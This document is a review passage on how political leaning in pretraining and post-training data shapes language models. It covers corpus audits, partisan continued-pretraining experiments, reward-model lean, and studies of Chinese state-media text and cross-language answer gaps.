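The broadest audit is by Ceron and colleagues, who also designed the stance score for models. They drew random samples from Dolma 3, RefinedWeb and The Pile, the corpora behind Olmo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia, and left out collections of code. Because corpora of this size do not fit in a computer's memory, they used reservoir sampling, which reads through a corpus once and gives every document the same chance of being selected. The samples from RefinedWeb and The Pile contained 200,000 documents each.

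Two language models, Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B, then labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The researchers instructed them to consider partisan vocabulary, agreement with party positions, and which aspects of an issue the document covered or left out. If only one model reported a leaning, the document got that label. If one model chose left and the other chose right, the researchers used Gemma's label. The neutral documents were mostly non-political. When the researchers grouped them by topic, the largest groups included casual conversation, Python programming and arithmetic problems.

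Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all three corpora, by 1.77 to 1 in Dolma 3, 2.27 to 1 in RefinedWeb and 2.55 to 1 in The Pile. Both kinds are rare. In RefinedWeb, 3.0 per cent of documents (6,089) leaned left and 1.3 per cent (2,676) leaned right. These counts are large enough that random sampling would shift the ratio by only about 5 per cent either way.

Left-leaning and right-leaning text also come from different kinds of site. In the version of Dolma used for Olmo 2, the largest news outlets supplied 11 per cent of left-leaning documents and 7 per cent of right-leaning ones, while the largest blog platforms supplied 12 and 17 per cent. The *Guardian* and *HuffPost* were the main left-leaning sources. Right-leaning text came more from younger online outlets such as FreeRepublic and Townhall than from *National Review* or the *Telegraph*. In Olmo 2's midtraining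 data, which had stricter quality filtering, the news outlets' share of right-leaning text fell to 1 per cent, and the most prominent remaining sources included Conservapedia and the Institute for Creation Research. This mixture contains more progressive than conservative opinion in newspaper prose. Under the writer formula, a prompt written like a newspaper article should therefore produce more left-leaning continuations than the overall ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning text suggests.

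### Correcting the ratio

Ceron and colleagues tested their classifiers on news articles from 94 popular American outlets. Two annotators with postgraduate degrees had rated each article on a seven-point scale from very left to very right, and a third person settled disagreements. Both classifiers missed more left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones, usually by labeling them neutral, so the raw ratios probably understate the imbalance.

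A standard correction uses two error rates. Precision is the share of documents labelled left that really lean left, and recall is the share of all left-leaning documents that the classifier finds. Then

true count ≈ labelled count × precision / recall

Gemma had a precision of 0.865 and a recall of 0.502 on left-leaning articles, and 0.871 and 0.681 on right-leaning ones. For Dolma 3 this gives

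1.77 × (0.865 / 0.502) / (0.871 / 0.681) ≈ 2.4

Qwen's error rates give 2.7, and those of the two models combined give about 2.3.

The correction assumes that the classifiers are as accurate on blogs, forums and sermons as on American news. It also assumes that their precision stays the same when the mix of documents changes, which is harder to accept. Neutral articles made up 39 per cent of the test set, but about 95 per cent of the documents in a corpus are neutral, so the classifiers have far more chances to mistake a neutral document for a partisan one. Gemma wrongly gave a leaning to 9 per cent of the neutral news articles. At that rate, its false positives across a whole corpus would outnumber all the documents it flagged. Its error rate on the corpus must be much lower, since a Python tutorial is easier to recognise as neutral than a report from Congress, but nobody has measured it.

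Even a low rate of false positives would affect the measured imbalance. Suppose the classifiers wrongly labelled 1 per cent of RefinedWeb's neutral documents as left- or right-leaning. If these errors were split evenly between the two sides, removing them would raise the ratio of left- to right-leaning documents from 2.27 to about 3.0. If all of them were labelled left-leaning, removing them would lower the ratio to about 1.6. Left-leaning documents would still outnumber right-leaning ones in both cases, but the size of the imbalance is uncertain.

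The labellers are also language models, which may have leanings of their own. *LLMs left, right, and center* (2024) asked GPT-4 to rate the political leaning of news sites and found its ratings slightly further left than Media Bias/Fact Check's. A model could instead treat left-leaning prose as neutral, which would explain the low recall on left-leaning articles. Another problem is that the instructions list "death tax" as right-leaning and "estate tax" as left-leaning, although "estate tax" is the tax's official name.

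Ceron and colleagues used human labels for whole news outlets to check for political imbalance in pretraining data. Of the 94 outlets, 74 leaned left and 20 leaned right. The left-leaning outlets supplied 84.6 per cent of the matched documents in Dolma 3, compared with the 79 per cent they would have supplied if every outlet had contributed equally. The average left-leaning outlet therefore supplied about 1.5 times as many documents as the average right-leaning one, and about 1.6 times as many in RefinedWeb. This is evidence of a moderate imbalance towards the left, though only for large American news sites.

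### Stances on eight policy issues

A left-right label cannot show which policies a document supports. The researchers had another model, Qwen3.6 27B, decide whether each left- or right-leaning document supported, opposed or took no position on eight policy issues. They checked it against 200 documents that two people had annotated. On average 77 per cent of its labels were correct when it assigned a given stance, and it found 88 per cent of the cases it should have found. It did worst on law and order. A corpus's score on an issue is

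(supporting − opposing) / (supporting + opposing)

The Pile sample, for example, had 1,061 documents in favour of more environmental protection and 313 against, which gives a score of 0.54. The table shows scores calculated from the published counts for The Pile and two sets of Olmo 2's training data.

| Policy issue | The Pile | Dolma (Olmo 2 pretraining) | Example dialogues (Olmo 2 post-training) |
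|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded environmental protection | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Liberal society | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.94 |
| Expanded social welfare state | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Open foreign policy | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| Restrictive migration policy | −0.07 | −0.17 | −0.67 |
| Law and order | −0.16 | −0.15 | −0.39 |
| Liberal economic policy | −0.47 | −0.52 | −0.42 |
| Restrictive financial policy | −0.47 | −0.56 | −0.53 |

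The two pretraining corpora lean the same way on every issue. Opinion within each is mixed, and The Pile is almost evenly split on migration. The post-training dialogues are much more one-sided on social and environmental questions, though some of their scores are based on few documents (73 for financial policy).

Ceron and colleagues then compared each corpus's eight scores with the eight stance scores of the model trained on it. The correlation was 0.92 for the base version of Olmo 3, 0.88 for Falcon2 and 0.66 for Pythia, where it was not statistically significant. They conclude that training data plays a central role in models' political leanings.

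Eight points are very few for a correlation. Fisher's method gives a 95 per cent interval by converting r to a scale on which its errors are roughly normal:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with standard error 1 / √(n − 3)

For Falcon2, r = 0.88 gives z = 1.376, and n = 8 gives a standard error of 1/√5 = 0.447. The interval for z is 1.376 ± 1.96 × 0.447, or 0.50 to 2.25, which converts back to an interval for r of 0.46 to 0.98. The same calculation gives 0.61 to 0.99 for Olmo 3 and −0.08 to 0.93 for Pythia. These intervals overlap too much to tell from these figures whether Olmo 3 matches its corpus better than Pythia does. The true intervals are wider still, because the method treats the eight issues as independent, whereas people who favour a larger welfare state also tend to favour more environmental protection.

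The main problem is that the corpora are too similar, and adding more issues would not solve it. Their scores correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, and those of RefinedWeb and The Pile correlate at 0.997. If Falcon2's answers match RefinedWeb, they must match The Pile almost equally well, even though Falcon2 never trained on The Pile.

Even without learning from any corpus, a model that gave +1 to the four issues in the table that left-wing parties usually support and −1 to the other four would produce answers that correlate at 0.90 with The Pile's scores. A high correlation therefore shows mainly that a corpus and a model both lean left. A left-leaning labeller could also produce part of the correlation by reading ambiguous documents as support for left-wing policies.

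A match on foreign policy would also be a match between opinions on different questions. The foreign policy statements that the models answered mostly concern the European Union, while the documents mostly concern the Middle East, Russia, Guantanamo and American trade.

### Supreme Court cases and C4

Narrower questions give more data points and more room for corpora to differ. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2025) used 32 US Supreme Court cases on which political scientists had surveyed the public. In one case, the Court ruled that states could not ban religious gatherings during the Covid pandemic, and 77 per cent of Republican respondents agreed, compared with 29 per cent of Democrats.

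The researchers put each question to eight post-trained models in six formats and sampled 30 answers. They then searched five open corpora for documents on each case, using the parties' names and words for the issue. They had Llama 3 70B rate how strongly each document supported the Court's decision, on a scale from 1 to 5. For the case on religious gatherings, 96 documents from Dolma averaged 3.57, which is mild support. The number of Dolma documents per case ranged from 57 to 2,005.

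Two versions of the original Olmo are the only models in the study known to have trained on exactly one of these corpora, Dolma. Their answers correlated with Dolma at 0.57 and 0.63. With 32 cases, the interval for 0.63 runs from about 0.36 to 0.80. The correlation with Dolma was also significantly stronger than those with the survey respondents, in a test for correlations that share a variable. These models' answers therefore resembled web text about the cases more than they resembled American public opinion.

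Here too, models did not clearly match their own corpus better than other sources. GPT-4o and Gemma, whose training data is not public, also correlated significantly with Dolma. Llama 3 70B matched Democratic respondents (0.48) about as well as it matched a public approximation of its corpus (0.53). BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, showed no significant match with any corpus used to represent its training data. On these court cases, Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR were close to one another, while C4 and The Pile stood further apart. The corpora differed more here than on the eight broad policy issues, so court cases are a better test of whether a model learned from one corpus and not another, but the study found no clear case of this.

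*From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) audited C4's text on 15 contested topics for political leaning. A language model scored each document several times under different political personas, and the researchers tested whether the scores departed from balance. Text on social and cultural topics such as abortion, gender equality and LGBTQ rights leaned clearly left, while text on economic topics was roughly balanced.

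*Unveiling Political Bias in C4*, a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI, reports that 11 of the 15 topics leaned left. C4's stances correlated at 0.56 with the answers of Llama 3.2 3B and at 0.40, which was not significant, with those of Gemma 3 4B. With 15 topics, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.56 correlation runs from about 0.07 to 0.83. The summary also shows that scores depended on the persona, ranging from slightly left of centre (−0.2) to clearly right (0.6) for one editorial on tax reform.

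Like Ceron and colleagues, the C4 audit found a left lean on social issues, but its economic results differ. It found mild support for free markets, whereas in The Pile, documents against liberal economic policy outnumbered those in favor by almost three to one. The corpora may differ, but the studies also defined topics and selected documents differently. The left lean on social issues has now appeared under several methods, while the measured economic lean varies with the study and its method.

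### Training on partisan text

An experiment can avoid these problems by changing only the text. The best-known example is *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, by Feng, Park and colleagues (2023). They built six collections of about equal size. Three contained left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news, sorted by the ratings of the media-monitoring site AllSides, and three contained Reddit posts from left-leaning, non-political and right-leaning forums. To avoid creating hateful models, they removed posts and articles that a classifier labeled hateful. They then continued pretraining two models from 2019, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on each collection.

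The researchers measured the results with the Political Compass Test, whose two scales run from −10 to 10. GPT-2 wrote a response to each of the test's statements, and a classifier judged whether the response agreed with the statement. RoBERTa fills gaps in text rather than predicting the next token, so the researchers gave it a sentence with a blank where "agree" or "disagree" would go and compared the probabilities of words expressing agreement and disagreement.

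Left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and right-leaning text generally moved them right. The largest shift came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which took RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. Most shifts were much smaller:

| Continued pretraining of RoBERTa on | Average change, social score | Average change, economic score |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 1.60 | 0.90 |
| News | 0.64 | 0.61 |

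Training for longer on more partisan text did not drive the scores to the extremes. Models trained on text from after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017 mostly ended up further from the centre than models trained on text from before it.

These shifts are better evidence of cause than any audit, but the test's scores are unstable. Röttger and colleagues later moved GPT-3.5's social score by 2.5 points by changing how the prompt asked for an opinion, which is about four times the average effect of news on RoBERTa. Such noise could explain a shift of 0.6 points but is unlikely to explain one of six.

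Feng and colleagues compared 14 existing models and found BERT and its relatives more socially conservative than the GPT family. They suggest that the early models learned more from books and the later ones from more liberal web text. This is only a hypothesis, and the comparison is weak because the BERT models filled in blanks while the GPT models wrote responses.

The researchers also tested whether partisan pretraining affects how a model performs practical tasks. They trained five versions of RoBERTa, the original and four partisan ones, to detect hate speech and false political claims. Overall accuracy on hate speech hardly differed, ranging from 88.3 to 88.8 per cent on one of the two test sets. The partisan versions differed more when scored separately for each group targeted. On hate speech against Black people, the version trained on left-leaning news scored 89.9 and the one trained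 on right-leaning Reddit posts scored 88.0. On hate speech against white people, the right-leaning Reddit version scored 86.9 and the left-leaning Reddit version 85.1.

In detecting misinformation, left-leaning versions were stricter with right-leaning outlets and more lenient with left-leaning ones, and right-leaning versions did the reverse. The original model was 88.8 per cent accurate, compared with 86.0 per cent for the version trained on right-leaning Reddit posts. Combining the partisan versions' judgments raised accuracy to 90.9 per cent, so their errors partly cancelled out. These differences are small, but they would affect many decisions in a moderation system that makes millions.

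Attempts to repeat the work on newer models have produced conflicting results. *From Data to Model in Bias* reports evidence from fine-tuned models that bias in web text can pass into their answers. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that fine-tuning changed models' scores, but that the political content of the data made no distinct difference. If further training on any text can change a score, a shift after training on left-leaning text does not by itself show that the politics of the text caused it. Feng and colleagues' centrist collections are therefore the right comparison, and the opposite shifts after left- and right-leaning text are more convincing than either shift alone. Neither newer study adds partisan text to a full pretraining run. Chinese state media provide another natural test, since one side controls much of the text there.

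Telling a model to adopt a political persona takes less compute than retraining it. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested such personas on a task that involves judging the sentiment of text towards a political topic. Right-wing personas lowered accuracy by 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, and left-wing ones by 0.10. The similar drops suggest that playing any partisan role harms performance on the task, whereas Feng and colleagues found that the damage depended on whose speech the model was judging.

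### The left lean in chatbots: data or post-training?

Researchers broadly agree that post-trained models lean left on social and cultural questions, as *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) summarises. In the United States this lean has become a political dispute, and developers have begun to publish their own tests. Anthropic released one that covered six models in November 2025, according to Harvey (2025), in *Can AI Describe Your Politics Better Than You Can?*

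The lean varies by issue, so any explanation of it also has to account for the exceptions. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) prompted 43 models to vote on 1,221 congressional bills, rule on Supreme Court cases and answer 46 questions from a large voter survey. A single model could be left of strong Democrats on some issues and right of strong Republicans on others. Many models looked moderate overall only because such positions cancelled out.

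The balance of the corpus is the simplest explanation, and the writer formula gives a rough estimate of its effect. The corrected ratio for Dolma 3 is about 2.3 left-leaning documents to each right-leaning one. If nine in ten left-leaning writers and one in ten right-leaning writers support some policy, a model that imitates this mixture would support it 66 per cent of the time, or 61 per cent with the uncorrected ratio of 1.77. That fits the weak but mostly left-leaning answers that Ceron and colleagues got from base models, but not an assistant that takes the same side almost every time.

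Part of the gap can come from how researchers collect the answers. Ceron and colleagues sampled with the randomness setting at 1, so a model with a 66 per cent preference would give the other answer about a third of the time. Aldahoul and colleagues set it to zero, which makes a model give its most probable answer every time, so a modest majority in the corpus could look like a firm conviction.

Larger models might also reproduce the political balance of their training corpus more faithfully. *Large Means Left* (2025) found a stronger left lean in models with more parameters and suggested that the training data was the likely source. But larger models are also better at following the question, which would strengthen a lean from any source.

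The main evidence that post-training is the cause comes from comparing base models with the assistants built from them. Aldahoul and colleagues placed three base models near the political centre and their post-trained versions near strong Democrats. On a different subject, *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) found that post-training moved models towards the position of the developer's own country or region at six of seven companies. The base models were often much more neutral. However, a base model may score near the centre only because it chooses options without regard to the question. If so, post-training that only taught it to answer properly would bring out a lean it already had.

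Post-training data could also add a political lean. In Olmo 2's example dialogues, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by almost 12 to 1, and in its preference data by about 6 to 1. Only about 2 per cent of either set was political, but the model trains on this text last, and it has the same format as a user's question. The people who rate answers may matter too. Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* notes that the annotators companies hire to mark answers as good or bad may hold different opinions from the public. Xu and colleagues found no correlation between Olmo's stances on the court cases and its post-training data, but the dialogue data had relevant documents for only 15 of the 32 cases and the preference data for only 10.

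The corpus also affects post-training. Many developers train a reward model, usually from an existing language model, to score answers, and then train the assistant to get high scores. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models inherit differences in values from the language models they are built on. These differences persisted when the researchers varied the source and amount of preference data. A political lean that seems to appear in post-training may therefore have come from the corpus through the reward model.

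### Truthfulness and left-coded claims

Another possibility is that developers train models to be accurate, and that accurate statements happen to overlap with left-wing ones. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) tested this with reward models, which score statements rather than answer questions. Tam proposes that forced choice between survey options causes part of the lean in chatbots, but it can't cause a lean in reward models' scores.

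The researchers had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, on the same topic and in a similar style. Three existing reward models, trained on ordinary human preferences, all scored the left-leaning statements higher on average. The researchers then trained their own reward models, starting from three sizes of the base Pythia model, to prefer true statements to false ones. The four training datasets covered common misconceptions, claims based on Wikipedia, school science and very basic facts about the world. The researchers removed the political content they found, which was at most about 2 per cent of any dataset. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the resulting reward model still preferred the left-leaning statements, and the preference was usually stronger in larger models.

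One explanation is that false statements and right-leaning statements share some feature of style, such as more negative words. Fulay and colleagues tested this by training a very simple model that uses only short sequences of words. It reproduced the left lean for the basic facts, which a language model had written, but not consistently for the other three sets, and the researchers leave the cause open.

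Their results by topic count against the idea that the models lean left because left-wing positions are truer. If that were the cause, the lean should be largest where the two sides dispute established facts. In the paper's regression, the truth-trained models preferred left-leaning statements about climate change by only 0.07 points of reward, but preferred those about labour unions by 0.23, although whether unions are good is mostly not a question of fact. The models preferred right-leaning statements about the death penalty by 0.15 and about taxes by 0.03.

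A more likely link is the kinds of writers in the corpus. Ceron and colleagues found that left-leaning documents come more often from established newspapers, and that left-leaning documents about climate emphasize scientific authority. Training a model to favor careful factual statements may make it imitate the writers who produce them, and so express their other opinions, including their views on unions. This would explain why removing political content from the truthfulness data did not remove the lean. It is still an inference, because none of these studies repeated the truthfulness training on a model whose factual pretraining text came mainly from conservative writers.

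*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) makes the stronger claim that models trained to meet the usual aims of alignment must lean left. That claim is hard to defend as a general rule, given the exceptions on taxes and the death penalty and the conservative positions that Aldahoul and colleagues found on some issues.

The evidence fits the view that pretraining data gives models a moderate political lean, strongest on social questions, and that post-training makes this lean more consistent and probably larger. Question format increases some measurements of the lean but cannot explain the preferences of reward models. The role of pretraining data has the least direct support. Feng and colleagues showed that partisan text can shift a small model's political lean, but none of these studies changed the political balance of a full pretraining corpus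 and then measured the resulting assistant.

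## State-controlled media and differences between languages

English corpora lean left, but they contain writers from both sides. Where a government controls the press, it can write part of the training text itself and keep its critics from publishing. A model trained on such text may give different political answers depending on the language of the question.

Most of the evidence comes from six linked studies in *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026). They looked for official text in training data, trained models on it, and compared models' answers across languages. Only the training study tests the effect of training data experimentally, while the rest are audits.

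### Official wording in a Chinese corpus

Waight and colleagues began with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. One contains about 531,000 newspaper articles that an earlier study had traced to scripts from the central government. The other contains about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches users Xi Jinping Thought. They searched for the same wording in the 189 million Chinese documents of CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus made from Common Crawl.

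Their measure compares the five-word sequences in two documents:

similarity(a, b) = Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ / √(Σᵢ aᵢ² × Σᵢ bᵢ²)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the number of times that sequence i occurs in each document, and a pair counts as a match at 0.2 or above. Suppose an article has 200 different sequences and a web page has 800, each occurring once. The pair reaches 0.2 if the two share 80 sequences, because 80 / √(200 × 800) = 0.2. A page can therefore match if it repeats 40 per cent of an article among unrelated material. Two research assistants checked pairs just above the cut-off for signs that text had been copied from one document to the other or from a common source. One saw such signs in 86 per cent of the pairs, and the other in 95 per cent.

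About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 per cent. The rate was 3 to 24 per cent among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, depending on the keyword, and close to the overall rate among documents about football or the weather. The higher figures matter more for a model's values, since its answer to a question about the Communist Party depends mainly on text about the Party.

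There are about 41 times as many matches as documents from Chinese Wikipedia's own site, but that ratio compares documents identified by their wording with documents identified by their web address. When the researchers searched for Wikipedia's wording by the same method, they found it in 0.13 per cent of documents, which lowers the ratio to about 12.

Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked all of those sites would still keep the other 88 per cent. Most of the matching documents shared only some passages with an official article, often on a page that combined several items. Waight and colleagues think the spread of standard official phrasing across the Chinese internet probably accounts for more of the matches than newspapers carrying the scripts.

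### Phrases that commercial models remember

Outsiders can't search the corpora behind ChatGPT or Claude, so the second study tested what the models had memorised. Waight and colleagues picked the 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished the official articles from other Chinese web text. They gave five GPT and Claude models the first ten words of each phrase and compared each model's continuation with the real one. A phrase counted as memorised if changing fewer than 40 per cent of the characters would turn the model's continuation into the real one.

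The models reproduced between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the official phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the rest of CulturaX. The common phrases are a demanding comparison because they include stock notices in which websites disclaim the views in articles they reprint. In a sample of web text, the openings of the official phrases had more varied continuations than those of the common phrases, so the official phrases were not simply easier to guess.

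Many of the official phrases are slogans, such as a formula that runs from Xi Jinping Thought to the "Four Consciousnesses" and the "Four Confidences". A model could learn these from thousands of pages without seeing any particular scripted article, so the researchers also tried three-sentence passages chosen at random from scripted articles carried by many newspapers. The models reproduced some of those too.

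### Training Llama 2 on scripted news

Neither study shows that official text changes a model's answers. To test that, Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, an open model from 2023 that had seen very little Chinese, and gave separate copies continued pretraining on three bodies of Chinese text:

- news articles that the government had scripted
- unscripted articles from the same state-controlled press, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length
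- random web pages from CulturaX, matched by length, without documents that resembled the official collections

The researchers saved each copy after every 6,400 training examples, up to 64,000. They then gave each saved copy the same short post-training on 6,706 instructions and answers, nearly all in English, so that it could respond to questions. They asked each copy 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from a Llama 2 that had received only the post-training, and chose the answer more favourable to China. Choosing the copy's answer 50 per cent of the time would mean no change.

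After training on 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80 per cent of the time. All three kinds of text raised favourability, but scripted news raised it most. With 144 questions, sampling error alone is about 7 percentage points either way, and the real uncertainty is larger because many of the questions share a template.

Comparing the scripted-news model only with the original would have mixed several effects. Any Chinese text gives the model more Chinese writers to imitate, and they may think better of their country than foreigners do. News adds an official tone and a focus on government business. The random web pages account for the general effect of Chinese text, and the unscripted articles account for the effect of state-controlled Chinese news. The difference between the results for scripted and unscripted news is the best available estimate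 of the effect of the government's own wording.

However, Waight and colleagues matched articles by broad subject, such as local politics or business and finance, so a scripted article about a speech by Xi Jinping could be paired with an unscripted one about a county budget. Some of the gap between the two kinds of article may therefore come from subject matter. On the other hand, the state also controls the newspapers that published the unscripted articles, so the gap leaves out any influence that both kinds share.

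The answers show that the changes were uneven. The table summarises how models trained on 64,000 examples answered two of the paper's questions.

| Continued pretraining | Is China an autocracy? | Are Chinese local elections fair and just? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | To a certain extent |
| Random Chinese web pages | Yes, led by the Communist Party | Yes, under a multi-party system |
| Unscripted state-controlled news | No, it has a hybrid system | Yes, but the government may influence results |
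| Scripted news | No, it is a democracy | Yes, under strict government oversight |

On elections, the model trained on random web pages was more favourable than the one trained on unscripted news, and it was wrong about the party system. The comparison also records only which answer is more favourable, not by how much. A model whose answers became slightly more favourable on four questions out of five would score 80 per cent. Waight and colleagues therefore also had GPT-4o rate each answer on its own, and scripted news again produced the largest rise.

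The effect was strongest in simplified Chinese, the script of the training text. It carried over to traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many tokens with it, and less strongly to Korean. English answers about China also became more favourable, but by a smaller amount. Answers about other countries changed much less.

### What a small, old model can show

Llama 2 is useful for this experiment because it was trained on very little Chinese, so its training data probably included almost no official Chinese text. But each new document therefore influences it more than it would influence a model already trained on the work of many Chinese writers. Continued pretraining may also exaggerate the effect, because the new text comes last and in concentrated form.

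The 6,400 examples held at most 512 tokens each, or no more than 3.3 million in total, compared with 5.9 trillion in Olmo 3's pretraining. But in a commercial developer's corpus, the same text would be mixed with far more other text, and the experiment can't show how much influence it would still have. To save computing power, the researchers also trained only a small set of added weights, whereas real pretraining trains the whole network.

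Llama 3.1 8B, a later model, showed much the same effect. Translating the post-training examples into Chinese weakened the effect of all three corpora, which suggests that an assistant with extensive Chinese post-training might be less affected. The experiment is good evidence that official text can push a model towards the government's positions, but it is a weak basis for estimating how far such text has pushed any current assistant.

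### The same question in Chinese and English

If official text influences commercial models too, their answers should be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, GPT-3.5 answered the same questions in both languages. The researchers translated the answers into one language, and nine research assistants, who did not know the original language of each answer, chose the more favourable one. They chose the answer to the Chinese question 75.3 per cent of the time for questions about China and 52.8 per cent of the time for other questions, which is close to chance.

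Language models then judged a larger set of answers in the same way. The Chinese-language answer was more favourable to China in 68.8 per cent of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 88.2 per cent for the larger Claude Opus, 72.6 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 84.0 per cent for GPT-4o. Correcting the results with human labels changed them little. Several models also described Russia and North Korea more favourably in Chinese, but showed no clear pattern for the United States or Britain.

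The fifth study repeated the test with real people's questions that mentioned Xi or the Party: 822 from a public archive of ChatGPT conversations and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites. The gap appeared in every model. In a sample from the archive, about half of the requests on Chinese politics asked for text to use in school essays or at work, so a slanted answer may end up in writing that other people read.

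### Press freedom in 37 countries

In the sixth study, Waight and colleagues looked beyond China to 37 countries, such as Turkmenistan, Hungary and Sweden, that are each home to at least 70 per cent of the world's speakers of their national language. Each country's media probably supply much of the text in that language. The researchers asked four GPT and Claude models a total of 4,941 questions about the countries' leaders and institutions, in both English and the national language, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index.

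The less free a country's press, the more often the models gave the more favourable answer in its own language. In the countries with the freest press, the models showed little difference between languages or were slightly more critical in the national language. The pattern generally disappeared when the researchers asked about the United States in the same languages, so these languages do not make models more positive about everything.

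A correlation across countries does not control for many other differences between them. The six countries in the freest category are all Nordic or Baltic, and the six in the least free category are India, Pakistan, Turkmenistan, Tajikistan, Türkiye and Vietnam. The two groups also differ in wealth, political history and the amount of text online.

### Newer models

Waight and colleagues have since repeated several of the studies with current models and posted the results on the project's website. *Cross-National Audit* reports the same relationship with press freedom, and the researchers show it for GPT-5.5 in an article for Good Authority, a political science site. Newer models also tend to be even more positive about China in Chinese than older models were.

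The newer results also have limitations. In *Model Audit*, which compares answers in Chinese and English, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8 per cent of the questions in one or both languages and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5 per cent. The researchers left these questions out, though they may well be the most sensitive ones. A small gap between languages also does not prove that a model is balanced. *Cross-Model Audit* explains that DeepSeek V4 Pro's gap is small because the model favours China in both languages.

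The repeated result shows that the language gap was not limited to models from 2023 and 2024. It does not show what causes the gap, because nobody has trained versions of a current commercial model with and without official text.

### Other explanations for the language gap

The main rival explanation is ordinary national sentiment. Even without state influence, people writing in Chinese may think better of China than people writing in English do, and a model that imitates them would show the same gap. Waight and colleagues say their main task is to separate this sentiment from state influence. Their best evidence for state influence is that scripted news had a larger effect than other Chinese text, and that the gap shrinks or reverses where the press is free. If national sentiment alone were responsible, Swedish and Danish should also show a gap.

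This isn't conclusive, because national pride may differ between countries for reasons unrelated to the press. It is also hard to know what ordinary sentiment would be in a country where state media have shaped opinion for decades and criticism can be dangerous.

Post-training could also explain the effect. Developers reward answers that users like, so an assistant might learn to match the views that people writing in Chinese are likely to hold. The Llama experiment shows that official text can produce the effect without such rewards, but the audits of commercial models can't separate the two causes. Waight and colleagues accept that each study has other possible explanations, and argue that state influence best fits all six together. Their argument is reasonable for the direction of the effect, but it is still unknown how much of the gap in commercial models comes from official text.

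Models also lean differently across languages on subjects that have little to do with any government's reputation. Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, asked 11 models to write about 14 topics in 16 languages. For each topic and language, each model wrote passages supporting a position, opposing it and staying neutral. The researchers trained a classifier to separate the supporting passages from the opposing ones, then measured where the neutral passages fell between them.

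The language of the prompt accounted for 62 per cent of the systematic variation in this neutral point, and the choice of model for 12 per cent. Systematic variation was only 12 per cent of the total, so language explained about 7 per cent of the total variation. The remaining 88 per cent came from differences between prompts that shared a model, language and topic but were worded differently. Language had the largest effect on democracy and gender and the smallest on renewable energy, and no language was consistently more conservative than the others.

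The pattern was similar across developers, and the average of ten models predicted the eleventh's pattern with a correlation of 0.61. Shared web text could produce this, but so could the translated prompts, which were the same for every model. Amayuelas and colleagues had no access to the training data and could not trace the cause. Since answers differ this much between languages on ordinary policy topics, a gap between Chinese and English is weak evidence of state influence by itself. The case for state influence depends heavily on the Llama experiment and the comparison with press freedom.

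### Adding text and removing it

A government can change a corpus by adding favourable text or by removing critical text. Suppose a corpus has 500 favourable and 500 critical documents about a leader, and a model's answers reflect that mixture. To raise the favourable share to 80 per cent, the government could publish 1,500 more favourable documents or have 375 critical ones deleted. The effect on the model's answers would be about the same, but deletion takes a quarter as many documents.

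Removing criticism is also harder to detect and reverse than adding official text. An auditor can search for official phrasing, and a developer can filter out some of what the search finds, but deleted criticism leaves no text to search for. Filtering out official text doesn't restore the criticism, so a developer would have to find it elsewhere, for example in the writing of exiles.

The Llama experiment only tested adding text to the training data, so it didn't measure the effect of censorship, which keeps text out. Random Chinese web pages also made the model more favourable to the government. Censorship may help explain this, because it leaves less criticism of the government online, but ordinary national sentiment would have the same effect. The press freedom index doesn't separate censorship from state publishing either, because governments that censor the press usually publish through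 it as well.

The addition of controlled pages and the loss of independent ones have both changed the English web, though censors did not cause the loss. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) counted pages from state media in FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart. They counted public broadcasters such as the BBC as state media, but distinguished editorially independent outlets from controlled ones. Controlled outlets' share of the English state-media pages rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025. The share rose in 2016 because the number of controlled pages more than doubled. It jumped after mid-2024 mostly because independent publishers began blocking crawlers, which kept their pages out of the data.

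The 93 per cent figure depends partly on which outlets are labelled as controlled. Li and colleagues applied 2025 ratings to every year, and those ratings count Voice of America and other US government broadcasters as controlled. With 2022 ratings, the share rises from 33 to 82 per cent. State media of both kinds also made up only 0.19 per cent of English pages in 2025, so the change probably has little effect on how a model answers most English questions. It could matter more for a narrow dispute, such as the one over Crimea. A case study of controlled outlets in Russia and Ukraine included about 216,000 English articles from Russia and 4,000 from Ukraine. Russian outlets wrote that Crimea "rejoined Russia", while Ukrainian outlets wrote that Russia annexed it.

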